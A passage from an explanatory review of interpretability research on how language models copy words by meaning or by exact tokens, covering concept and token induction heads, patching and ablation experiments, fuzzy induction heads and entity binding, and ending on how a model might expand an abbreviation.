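| Antonyms | "messy", "neat" | The meaning |
| English copying | "recover", "recover" | The meaning or the exact tokens |
| Nonsense copying | "ence Camer", "ence Camer" | The exact tokens |

Translation is a useful test because the tokens of the two languages rarely line up. In one of the paper's examples, the French for "potatoes" takes four tokens and the English word takes two, "pot" and "atoes", so a model can't translate it by replacing one token at a time. The team also tested synonyms and two kinds of capitalisation.

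Each task had 1,024 prompts. The researchers scored only the first token of each answer. In the tasks that change the word, they left out pairs that begin with the same token, since a model could get those right by copying. They then replaced the outputs of selected heads, at every position, with their averages over 1,024 random documents, disabling larger and larger groups from the top of each ranking.

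In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

| Task | Without the top concept induction heads | Without the top token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Nonsense copying | Little change | Accuracy drops |
| English copying and capitalisation | Little change | Little change |

Together, the first two rows show that task difficulty can't explain both results. Translation suffers when the concept induction heads are missing. On its own, that could mean translation is harder than copying and fails first under any damage. But nonsense copying fails first when the token induction heads are missing.

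English copying still works when either group is disabled, probably because the model can use the other. This is an inference, since the team disabled the two groups only separately. Disabling both at once would test it directly, and English copying should then fail as well.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The paper plots accuracy relative to that of the intact model, and Llama-2-7b was poor at synonyms even when intact, so the lack of change on that task means less. The experiment also scored only the first token, so it doesn't show whether a damaged model could have finished a longer word.

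### Where the separation is less clear

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, but capitalisation in Llama-3-8b seemed to rely on both groups of heads. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling the concept induction heads also damaged nonsense copying, which fits the greater overlap between the two rankings in that model.

Pythia-6.9b is the exception, because disabling its token induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left English copying and capitalisation fairly intact. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation. They suggest that the two kinds of induction are partly fused in this model, but this is untested. In all four models, disabling the concept induction heads still hurt the tasks that depend on meaning much more than the others.

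The researchers had found the concept induction heads by their effect on multi-token names, so they also checked whether the experiment merely separates long words from short ones. They repeated part of it in Llama-2-7b with words of one, two or three tokens, using 256 prompts per task. Disabling the concept induction heads harmed translation of single-token French words less, but the difference between translation and exact copying remained, and it was clearer for words of two and three tokens.

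This makes sense if a token induction head can sometimes help with meaning. When a word is a single token, the vector at that position represents both the token and the word, so a head that copies from it may also copy some of the word's meaning. In a multi-token word, the next token to copy and the end of the word are at different positions.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

Feucht and colleagues tested what a model writes when it has the meaning of a sentence but has trouble copying the tokens. They disabled the top 32 token induction heads in each model, about 3 per cent of the heads in Llama-2-7b, and gave the model a sentence twice to make it more likely to write the sentence again.

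Llama-2-7b paraphrased the sentence. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and it dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". It kept most of the meaning, including the "opalescent light" that the writer borrows from a poet.

The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people with a brain injury can still understand words but make errors of meaning when they read them aloud. One patient read "canary" as "parrot". The comparison is loose because the model mostly rephrased whole stretches of text and only sometimes replaced single words.

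The other models kept less of the meaning. In OLMo-2-7b's output, the speaker rereads the poet's lines, but in the original he rereads his own comments on them. Pythia-6.9b added that he had found the comments generally true, which is not in the original. With only 16 heads disabled, Pythia copied more faithfully.

Code gives a stricter test, since a paraphrase is correct only if it does the same thing as the original. The original was a loop that collects every second item of a list. Llama-3-8b was the only model to paraphrase it correctly, rewriting the loop as a single line with the same result.

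A list of English words gave the most varied results. Llama-2-7b turned "hospital", "visage" and "unlucky" into a short story about a woman in hospital whose face was covered in bandages after an unlucky accident. It replaced "visage" with "face" but kept the order of the list. Llama-3-8b copied the words without their numbers, while OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b didn't copy any of them.

These individual examples show that a model can keep the meaning while losing the wording, but not how often it does. The team chose to disable 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether.

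### Moving a word between languages

The ablations show which tasks need the concept induction heads, but a head could be necessary for translation without carrying the word. It might only signal that the model should translate. To find out what the heads carry, Feucht and colleagues patched their outputs from one translation prompt into another, adapting an experiment by Dumas and colleagues. Both prompts give five example translations and then a word to translate:

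1. The researchers run a prompt that asks for the Italian of the Spanish "niño" ("child"), and save the outputs of the top concept induction heads at the last position.
2. They run a second prompt, which asks for the Chinese of a different word, written in Japanese.
3. At the last position of the second prompt, they replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones. They do this again for each new token, up to a total of ten.

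Suppose that the Japanese word means "book". The answer shows what the heads have transferred:

| Answer | What the heads transferred |
|---|---|
| "Book" in Chinese | Nothing that affects the answer |
| "Book" in Italian | The output language |
| "Child" in Italian | The word and the output language, or the tokens of the Italian word |
| "Child" in Chinese | The meaning of the word |

With about 80 heads patched, Llama-2-7b wrote "孩子", Chinese for "child". The second prompt contained neither the Spanish word nor its meaning, so the heads must have supplied the meaning. They can't just have copied tokens, because neither prompt contained "孩子".

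Eighty heads is about 8 per cent of the model's total. The word-list experiment separated translation from nonsense copying most clearly at the same number, so the two experiments give the same size for the group.

The result also makes it less likely that these heads send only a general signal that a name is coming, since such a signal could not turn one Chinese word into another. But the experiment patches 80 heads together, so it doesn't show that each head carries meaning.

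The scoring is also generous. The team counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted translation or was part of one, so a single character from "孩子" would have been enough. This rule was probably meant to allow for incomplete answers, but it can also accept some wrong ones.

Feucht and colleagues repeated the experiment in Llama-3-8b and with two more sets of languages. The effect was weakest when they patched from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one.

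### Function vector heads change the language

Todd and colleagues had earlier found that the outputs of function vector heads, taken from a prompt of antonym pairs, could make a model produce antonyms in a new context. In a translation prompt, the task these heads signal includes the output language.

Feucht and colleagues therefore repeated the patching experiment with the top function vector heads. When they patched from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Patching the concept induction heads had changed the word but not the output language.

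But this worked for only one of the paper's two sets of languages. Patching from Spanish-to-Italian into Japanese-to-Chinese did not make the model answer in Italian. One possible reason is that the models were trained mainly on English. If patching merely disrupted the signal for Russian, the model might fall back on English even without a signal for English from the heads. Patching in the heads' average outputs would be a simple control, because these carry no signal for English in particular.

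Disabling the function vector heads also damaged the word-list tasks that depend on meaning, so ablation can't distinguish these heads from concept induction heads. To translate "chiens", a model needs both the meaning of the word and the information that it should translate into English, and it fails if either is missing.

The two groups of heads overlap. Head 14.1 in Llama-2-7b has the highest score of both kinds, and the scores have a weak positive correlation in all four models. Some of the damage from disabling the concept induction heads may therefore come from losing information about the task. Repeating the experiments without head 14.1 would show how much it contributes to each effect.

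Function vector heads and token induction heads overlap less. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that few heads ranked near the top for both, although heads of one type tended to have fairly high scores for the other. After disabling each type, they concluded that function vector heads are mainly responsible for learning from examples in a prompt.

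A model can also learn such tasks without learning to copy well. Şahin and colleagues compared an ordinary model with the one they had trained to copy less. They gave both models five examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and a new case to complete. The table shows average accuracy on 34 tasks.

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary model | Model with reduced copying |
|---|---|---|
| May include the correct answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
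| Never include the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model did worse when it could no longer copy an answer from the examples, so some of its apparent success came from copying. Function vector heads still formed in the model with reduced copying, and they remained important for these tasks. That model's accuracy on word translation was only 6.1 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for the ordinary model. Both models are too weak at translation for this result to be much evidence about the mechanism that copies by meaning.

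### Other evidence that content and language are separate

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for separate heads that handle language and meaning when models translate whole sentences. They gave models five example translations, altered in one of two ways. One version mixed the languages of the translations, so the examples no longer showed which language to write in. The other replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language, so the examples no longer showed that a translation should mean the same as its source.

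A sentence has many tokens, so the team compared the model's predictions after the normal and altered examples at every position in the correct translation, and measured the effect where the predictions differed most. They then patched each head and measured how much the patch restored the correct token.

In Gemma-3-12B, the two alterations identified mostly different heads. The top 5 per cent of heads for each had a Jaccard index of 0.13 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either), so each group shared about 23 per cent of its heads with the other. The same heads tended to matter in all 20 translation directions.

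Lasnier and colleagues then averaged the outputs of the top heads over many prompts. They gave the model a sentence without any instructions and added these averages at each token it generated. Using about 1 per cent of the heads from each group was enough for the model to translate roughly as well as it did with an explicit instruction.

This finding suggests that the signal for a translation task has separate parts, one for the language and one for keeping the meaning. This is not quite the same as the separation between function vector heads and concept induction heads. An average over many different sentences can't encode the meaning of any one of them, only a general instruction to preserve meaning, so both groups of heads probably resemble function vector heads.

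*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, comes closer to testing the content itself. In one experiment, a model named a shape in an image in response to questions in different languages. Patching a group of "gaze heads" from a run in another language never changed the language of the answer, but the model kept its original answer in only 13.8 per cent of cases. Patching 16 language heads changed the language in 95.3 per cent of cases and never changed the shape. Patching 32 random heads changed the language in 0.3 per cent of cases and never changed the shape.

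The separation is unusually clean, and the comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that any large patch would have the same effect. But the task doesn't involve retrieving an earlier phrase, so the result can't show that language models separate phrases from languages in the same way.

The gaze heads may also favour English somewhat. Their combined output was nearly the same when the question about an image was in a different language, but converting it into tokens gave the English name of the shape in all cases when the question was in German and in 84.2 per cent when it was in French. Feucht and colleagues similarly expect the representations in their models to be biased towards English, so a representation that a model can express in Chinese may still be closest to the English word.

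### Vector arithmetic with meanings and spellings

If the two groups of heads read different information, their weights should help separate a word's meaning from its spelling. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this in Llama-2-7b with well-known word analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "Greece" from the one for "Athens" and adding the one for "China" should give a vector close to the one for "Beijing".

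The raw vectors in the residual stream also contain information that has nothing to do with countries and capitals, such as how a word is spelled. In this invented example, the first two numbers describe the meaning of each word and the third describes its spelling:

| Word | Country | Capital city | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Beijing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
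| Tokyo | 4 | 1 | 5 |

"Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" is (3, 1, 5). This is 1 away from "Tokyo" and 5 away from "Beijing", so the nearest word is wrong. Without the third number, the result is (3, 1), which matches "Beijing" exactly.

To keep the meaning and discard the rest, the researchers used the OV circuits of the top 80 concept induction heads, since these determine what each head takes from a vector. They added the circuits together to form a single matrix, which they call a concept lens:

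L = Σ W_O W_V, summed over the 80 heads

The researchers took the vector at the last token of each word, at a chosen layer, and multiplied it by L before doing the arithmetic. A token lens uses the top 80 token induction heads in the same way. To make the words less ambiguous, they put a fixed phrase before them, such as "She travelled to" for cities and countries. An answer counted as correct if, of all the words in the task, the right one was nearest to the result.

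Accuracy rose from 47 per cent with raw vectors to 80 per cent with the concept lens. On capital cities, the arithmetic worked as well as giving the model five examples and asking for the answer. The token lens did better when the words differed in spelling or grammatical form, as in "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which gives "dancing".

Both lenses worked for nouns such as "cow" and "cows", where the plural changes the meaning as well as the spelling, but only the token lens worked for verbs such as "search" and "searches". Feucht and colleagues suggest this is because a verb's ending mostly marks agreement with its subject and adds little meaning.

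The improvement might have come from using attention head weights in general, so the researchers also tested a matrix built from all the heads. One of the two lenses did better than this matrix on most of the 14 tasks in a standard set of analogies, except those on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

Each lens is a sum of 80 such matrices, so it can use all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream and doesn't strictly project the vectors onto a smaller space. But the tasks need far fewer dimensions. Keeping only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, one sixteenth of the total, did not reduce accuracy.

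Some failures follow from the method itself. For opposites, the same vector would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and from "impossible" back to "possible". Only the zero vector could do this, and then the two words would have the same representation. Other failures are harder to explain, such as the poor results for present participles like "looking", which seem easy. The word nearest the result was also often one of those already in the sum.

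The experiment shows that the weights of the two groups of heads pick out different kinds of information. It doesn't change anything inside the model while the model runs, so the evidence that the model uses this information still comes from the ablations and the patching.

### Which layers read a name

The patching experiments treat the name's position as given and test what particular heads carry from it. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests which layers of Qwen3-8B-Base have to read a name, and whether the other words in the prompt matter. The model has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each.

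The experiment used 100 famous names. Half were a single token, such as "Orwell", and half were two tokens, such as "Emily Dickinson". Each name appeared in five prompts. In one, the person was described as "my friend" and the question was the friend's name. In another, the name was listed among "apple", "mouse" and "flute", and the question was which item is a person. The other three involved a name badge, a visitor's signature and a fact to remember.

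Their first method, "genie-in-a-bottle", lets the last position of the prompt read the name only within a chosen range of layers:

1. The researchers run the prompt with the name up to the first layer of the range, and save the vector at the name's position.
2. They insert this vector into a prompt that has a placeholder instead of the name. The last position can attend to it only within the range, and the researchers save the vector at the last position when the range ends.
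3. They insert that second vector into a new run of the placeholder prompt, at the same depth, and let the model finish.

If the model still outputs the right name, the layers in the range must be enough to read it. The researchers also stop the other tokens from attending to the name, because the last position could otherwise get the name from those tokens.

The second method, "attention lobotomy", cuts the connection between two positions by setting an attention weight to zero after the softmax. Suppose the last position attends to a name with weight 0.6 and to two other tokens with weights 0.3 and 0.1. The method changes 0.6 to 0 and keeps the other two weights the same. Removing the name before the softmax would raise those weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and this extra attention could itself change the answer.

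Ranges of 8, 10 or 12 layers in the first half of the model never recovered the name. In the second half, ranges around layer 20 and near the end recovered it most often, but around layer 24 the success rate fell sharply for the shorter ranges. Cutting attention to the name within eight-layer ranges gave a matching result. It did the most damage just past the middle of the model and at the end, and almost none around layer 24 in four of the five prompts.

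The two methods agree on which layers are enough to read the name and which layers the model normally needs. The team used the first method on fewer cases, with only single-token names and four of the prompts. They also left out names that the model got wrong once the other tokens could no longer attend to them.

The early layers still have an indirect role. When He and colleagues let layers outside the range attend to the placeholder, the model generally recovered the real name more often, even though the placeholder could be another person's name. They conclude that early attention to the right position helps later layers read from it, regardless of what the position holds when the early layers attend to it.

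### Why the model writes "George" for "Orwell"

In another experiment, He and colleagues stopped all the other tokens in the prompt from attending to the name but let the last position attend to everything. If the last position needs only the name, this should make no difference. In almost half of cases, the model instead gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell".

The model had evidently retrieved who the person was, since "George" does not appear in the prompt and must come from what the model knows about George Orwell. But without the other tokens' attention to the name, the model was less likely to reproduce the token it had read. It often wrote another name for the same person, much as the models without token induction heads paraphrased a sentence.

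The count of inexact names also includes "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien", which contains the name the model was supposed to copy. Answers like this may show only that the model tends to give full names. "George" for "Orwell" is better evidence that the model had trouble copying the exact name, because a model that could easily copy "Orwell" would be unlikely to give only the first name.

In the friend and list prompts, the model more often gave a wrong name or no name. When asked which item in the list was a person, it once answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". In these two prompts, the last position also attended much less to the name in the late layers. When the researchers restored that attention to its normal level, nearly all the answers referred to the right person again, though not always by the exact name.

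So the other tokens seem to help by guiding the last position to the name and by making the model more likely to reproduce the name exactly. The friend prompt shows why guidance may be necessary. The name follows the colon in "Here is a fact:", and the answer also follows a colon. A token induction head could use this match to find the name, but it would match "What" equally well, because "What" follows the colon in "Question:".

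Letting the other tokens attend to the name in just two layers greatly improved exact copying in the friend and list prompts. Layers 5 and 6 worked best, and they come long before the layers where the model retrieves the name for its answer.

The other tokens do not seem to store the name. When the researchers cut the last position's attention to the name but not to the other tokens, almost every answer was wrong. It is still unclear what the other tokens record that helps with exact copying.

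In one apparent exception, adding a description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" allowed the model to recover more names without attending to them directly. Adding a wrong profession or "a human" did not help. He and colleagues conclude that a description can store a name if it is true and closely associated with the person.

The model could produce the same pattern by guessing. Einstein is an obvious guess for "a physicist", although the researchers argue that this description rules out guessing because it could also describe Newton. A wrong profession would lead to a wrong guess, and "a human" would give the model no clue to the name. Using the same descriptions after a placeholder would show how many names the model can guess.

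### How this fits the two-route account

The "George" answers come from a newer model and a different kind of experiment, and they support the main claim of Feucht and colleagues. A model can retrieve what a name refers to and still fail to reproduce the name's tokens, so the two tasks must depend on at least partly different computations.

The two groups of layers might correspond to the two routes, with the group around layer 20 retrieving the person and the group near the end copying the token. In the models that Feucht and colleagues studied, concept induction heads are concentrated in the early to middle layers, and token induction heads are more often late. But He and colleagues did not identify individual heads, and their measure of success for ranges of layers counts "George" and "Orwell" alike. Reporting exact and inexact names separately for each range would test this idea.

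In the two-route account, a concept induction head reads the end of a phrase and a token induction head reads the next token to copy. This account does not easily explain the role of the other tokens. In Qwen3-8B-Base, exact copying often failed because other tokens had not read the name earlier, even though the last position could still read it directly. Exact copying therefore sometimes requires more than the right heads and access to the right position.

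Cutting off the other tokens may weaken the token induction heads, or it may affect another part of the model that selects between an exact copy and a familiar alternative. Measuring the outputs of both kinds of head during the "George" answers would help distinguish these explanations. Invented names would also help, because a model can replace "Orwell" with "George" only if it has learned about the person. If the model has two routes, an invented name should produce wrong answers where "Orwell" produces "George".

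## Getting from an abbreviation or other cue back to the phrase

Suppose an article introduces "air traffic control (ATC)" and later uses "ATC" alone. A model that then has to write the full phrase must recover it from the abbreviation. If "ATC" is a single token, it matches none of the tokens in "air traffic control", and a token induction head that finds the earlier "ATC" will promote the closing bracket that followed it.

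The order of the words causes another problem, because the vectors at "air" and "control" can't record that "ATC" will later stand for them. A head therefore can't just search for a phrase that carries the label "ATC". The model could still get back to the phrase in at least three ways:

- The earlier "ATC" can read the phrase before it, so it may store the phrase's meaning or a pointer to its position.
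- The key at "air" may record that the word begins with A, and the query at the new "ATC" may match words with that initial.
- The model may have learned in training what "ATC" means, and not need the definition at all.

No published study appears to use patching or ablation to find the heads that retrieve a phrase from its abbreviation. The acronym circuit in GPT-2 Small works in the opposite direction, from words to initials. The closest work, *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), studies how models retrieve singular and plural entities. We have to infer what such heads could do from other tasks where, as with abbreviations, the cue and the target share no tokens.

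### Matching on sound

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a poem in which one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam". At "gleam", a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, attends strongly to the line break after "dream". Because "gleam" has not appeared before, the head can't be matching exact tokens.

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, a tool for inspecting attention heads across many texts, to rank heads by how much they attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. High-scoring heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers made looser matches, which the team calls fuzzy induction. Some matched words across languages, matched opposites, or matched "aunt" with "uncle". Others matched the first item of one list with the first item of another.

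To see what "gleam" and the line break had in common, the team used QK attribution. This method starts by writing the vector at each position as a sum of features, which come from a separately trained network with 10 million of them. The score between two positions is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

*s* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ (W_Q *f*ᵢ · W_K *g*ⱼ) / √*d*

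Here *f*ᵢ is a feature at the current position with strength *a*ᵢ, and *g*ⱼ is a feature at the earlier position with strength *b*ⱼ. (This leaves out whatever the features fail to capture.) With two features on each side and invented numbers, the terms might be:

| Feature at "gleam" | With "line break after an 'ee' sound" | With "line break" |
|---|---|---|
| "'ea' sound at the end of a line" | 3.0 | 0.4 |
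| "Noun" | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The score is 3.7, and the match on sound accounts for about 81 per cent of it. In Haiku, the pair that contributed most was indeed an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. In a head that copies literally, the top pair would be "the current token is X" and "the token before this was X".

OV attribution does the same for the head's output, pairing each feature at the earlier position with the features that the head strengthens at the current one. For the rhyme head, the top pair was "this token is a line break" and "say a line break", as in ordinary induction. All the fuzzy matching happens in the QK circuit, and once the head attends to the line break, it copies it.

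A head for abbreviations could work in the same way, making an unusual match and then an ordinary copy. But word order makes the match easier in the poem, where the line break comes after "dream" and an earlier head can mark it with that word's sound. In "air traffic control (ATC)", the phrase comes before the cue, so a head that attends to whatever follows the cue will attend to the closing bracket, not the phrase. The rhyme head also retrieves only a line break, which is much easier to copy than a phrase.

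Attribution splits a score that the head has already computed into parts, so it shows what makes up the match but not how the prediction would change without it. It also covers only one pair of positions at a time. Luger and colleagues point out that this misses competition between positions, as when a head attends to one thing if it is present and to something else if not. An article with several abbreviations would have many such competing positions.

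*Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes explaining why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem. Most of the methods they tried take the attention pattern as given. They also found signs that several heads can work together to move the same feature. When they allowed each feature to move between positions through only one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. There may therefore be no single "abbreviation head."

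### Matching on information that another head has added

Another Haiku head shows that a match can depend on knowledge about the world. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country when one is not. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98 per cent of the time.

The head's weights explain this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the query and key weights transform them, the similarity falls to −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is about zero. The QK circuit therefore distinguishes the country's own cities from others and reduces attention to them.

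In an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The text had earlier mentioned "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and another head had attended from "a" to that name and written features related to Zambia at "a". When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Across replacements with the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

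Changing only the country changed the attention, which is good evidence that a head can match on information unrelated to the token it attends to. The gap between 0.87 and 0.27 suggests that something specific to "Ivory Coast" also matters. Luger and colleagues say they only partially understand this head, and many of its examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern.

The example suggests how the model could get around the word order in the article about airports. An earlier head could write information about "air traffic control" at the first "ATC", or even at the bracket. When "ATC" appears again, a later head could attend to that position and retrieve the information, even though the tokens of the phrase are elsewhere.

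### The answer selection head

Anthropic's researchers had previously found a head in Haiku that helps answer multiple-choice questions. Its query contained a feature indicating that the model was about to answer, its key contained a feature indicating the correct answer, and its OV circuit copied that answer's label.

Multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary text, and none were among the examples that activated the head most strongly. Luger and colleagues therefore looked at other cases, including a request for the sentiment of a passage and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key contained a feature that marked some content as relevant, and the query contained a feature indicating that the model was about to produce that kind of content. The OV circuit then copied the information stored at the key's position. The team concludes that the head helps the model repeat earlier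 material by identifying which entity the model is about to mention.

This is close to what a model needs when it expands "ATC". But the head can use a mark only if another part of the model has already made it. In a multiple-choice question, the question usually comes before the options, so the model can mark the right option as it reads the options. In the article, the phrase comes long before the model needs to retrieve it. The mark must therefore either be general, such as "this is a defined term", or be at a later position, where the model can read both the phrase and the abbreviation.

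The researchers also have doubts about their description. The head uses different features in each kind of text. For example, the feature for answering a multiple-choice question never appears together with the one for sentiment. The head might therefore be doing many separate jobs that happen to look alike. The researchers plotted its queries, keys and outputs, and found one continuous cloud with no separate clusters.

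Some evidence supports the view that the head does a single job. The team passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and checked which other features ended up nearby. These features also mark relevant content, and the head seems to treat them all as the same thing, although they are nearly unrelated to one another in the residual stream.

The team's best guess is that the head has one job, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and their description of it is too vague to predict what the head will do on a new text, so almost any example can seem to fit.

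### Heads that encode relations

Researchers have also looked for heads that encode relations between words other than the one between an abbreviation and its expansion. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, call a head a semantic induction head if it attends to one word and promotes a related word. For example, a head might attend to "pen" and promote "writing".

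They measured this with a relation index:

1. Find positions where the head attends to "pen" more than 2.2 times as much as to any other token.
2. Convert the head's output there into a probability for each token already in the text.
3. Subtract the average of these probabilities and set any negative results to zero.
4. Divide the result for "writing" by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the text contains four different tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.08, and the last is for "writing". The average is 0.04. Subtracting it from each probability and replacing negative results with 0 gives 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.04. The index is the value for "writing" divided by the total, 0.04 / 0.06, or about 0.67.

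The team tested InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, on scientific abstracts annotated with seven relations: part-of, compare, used-for, feature-of, hyponym-of (a type of something), evaluate-for and conjunction. For each relation, between 5 and 15 heads had clearly higher scores. None of the seven relations links an abbreviation to its expansion.

Many of the entities in the abstracts had several tokens, so Ren and colleagues replaced each entity with a single capital letter. This makes the index easy to calculate, but the test can't show whether a head could retrieve a multi-token phrase such as "air traffic control". Also, if a text contains four of these letters, a head that promotes capital letters in general will have an index of about 0.25 for every pair, related or not. Comparing each pair with an unrelated pair from the same text would show how much of the score comes from the relation.

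Semantic induction heads formed at about the stage of training when a model learned to find the pattern in a set of examples. Ren and colleagues infer that the heads play a crucial role in this ability, but the timing alone can't show that, and the main experiments don't disable any of the heads.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) provides better causal evidence for its method, MAPS, which reads relations from a head's weights without running the model on any text. García-Carrasco and colleagues did this for capital letters in the acronym circuit. MAPS does a similar calculation for the whole vocabulary, scoring every possible output token for each input token.

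To test a relation such as country to capital, MAPS takes a list of known pairs and counts how often the right capital is among the head's top tokens, usually the top 10 or 25. If the right capital appears for 20 of 40 countries, the head scores 0.5. Elhelo and Geva count a head as encoding a relation if it scores at least 0.15. In five of their six models, no random matrix with similar statistics scored that high.

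They then disabled the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B, and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads:

| Task | Intact model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% |

Disabling the country-to-capital heads barely changed accuracy on tasks that used other relations, but disabling the first-letter heads reduced it from 91 to 74 per cent. MAPS therefore finds heads that matter for a given relation, but some of them also matter for other relations.

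Its 20 relations don't include abbreviation to expansion. The closest one maps a word to its first letter, but expanding an abbreviation requires going from letter to word. Many words share a first letter, so a fixed table from letters to words couldn't identify which "A" word the article used.

MAPS could be extended to familiar abbreviations by checking whether a head maps the token "ATC" to "air". But this would find knowledge from training, and it would cover only the first word of the phrase because MAPS can't score multi-token outputs. Elhelo and Geva did test 11 relations with multi-token inputs, and the scores usually predicted the heads' behaviour about as well as they did for single-token inputs.

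The method also leaves out the QK circuit, so it doesn't show when a head will use a relation. For example, head 8.11 of GPT-2 Small, the most important letter mover in the acronym circuit, can copy 88 per cent of a list of names, judging by its weights. It promoted the name in only 23 per cent of cases when the sentence just mentioned it, but in 92 per cent when the prompt gave examples of copying. The head can help write "C" from "Cane" or repeat a whole name, depending on the text.

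### Linking two expressions that the text introduces together

If the abbreviation is new, the model's weights can't already link it to the phrase, so the model has to form the link while processing the text. Researchers call this entity binding and usually study it with short invented facts. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts such as one where Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, the model has to link him to Thailand rather than France.

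They propose that the model adds the same kind of tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. In simplified form, the vector at "Thailand" is:

vector at "Thailand" = content of "Thailand" + tag for the second pair

The vector at "Bob" also contains a tag for the second pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag belongs with his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts. They then switched the tags inside LLaMA-30B without changing the words, and asked about each person:

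| Tags switched | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Switching one set of tags made the model link each person to the wrong country, and switching both sets restored the right links. Random vectors had almost no effect. These results are strong causal evidence that the model uses the tags, because damage alone would not explain why the second switch undoes the first. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model linked the items another way.

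Tags could solve the problem of word order. The tag for the second pair doesn't depend on what the pair contains, so "control" could receive a tag before "ATC" appears, and "ATC" could then receive the matching one. This is an extrapolation from texts about people and countries, where every name is followed by a country in the same pattern. In an article, nothing at "control" indicates that an abbreviation is coming, so the model would have to tag many phrases that are never abbreviated.

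The direction also differs. Feng and Steinhardt gave the first member of a pair and asked for the second, but expanding "ATC" means going from the second to the first. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested both directions. They distinguish three ways to answer "Who loves tea?" after a list that ends "Tim loves tea":

- **By position:** the model works out that tea is in the fourth pair and retrieves the name from that pair.
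- **By the partner:** the model looks for the name that is stored together with "tea".
- **By a pointer:** the model uses "tea" to get a pointer to "Tim", and then follows it.

The second way, which they call lexical, can't work here. "Tim" comes before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" has no information about tea. It does work for "What does Tim love?", because the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim.

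To tell the three apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two texts and copied the residual stream at the last position from the second run into the first:

| Text | Pairs, in order | Question | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second | Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

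If the copied vector means "second pair", the model's answer should change from "tea" to "jam". If it means "Ann's partner", the answer should change to "ale", and if it is a pointer to "pie", the answer should change to "pie".

In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on position for groups near the start and end, but position explained only about 20 per cent of its answers in the middle. The pointer became important when the answer came first in its group, and the partner when the answer came last. A formula combining position, pointer and partner reproduced the model's predictions with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely.

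A vector that points to "pie" is hard to distinguish from one that already contains the answer "pie". The team therefore repeated the experiment with an answer, such as "cod", that was missing from the first text. Copying the vector from just before the model retrieves its answer did not make the model output "cod", but copying it from one layer later did. The earlier vector must have been a pointer, which had nothing to point to in a text without "cod".

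By analogy, a model that processes "air traffic control (ATC)" should need a pointer or the position to get back to the phrase. In "ATC (air traffic control)", the tokens of the phrase come after the abbreviation and can attend to it, so the model can search for them directly. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. These experiments also don't identify the heads involved, because they copy everything at the last position at once. The names and foods are short too, so it is unclear whether a pointer to a phrase would lead to its first token, which a model needs to copy the phrase token by token, or to its last, which seems to hold the meaning of the whole phrase.

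### What a direct test would need

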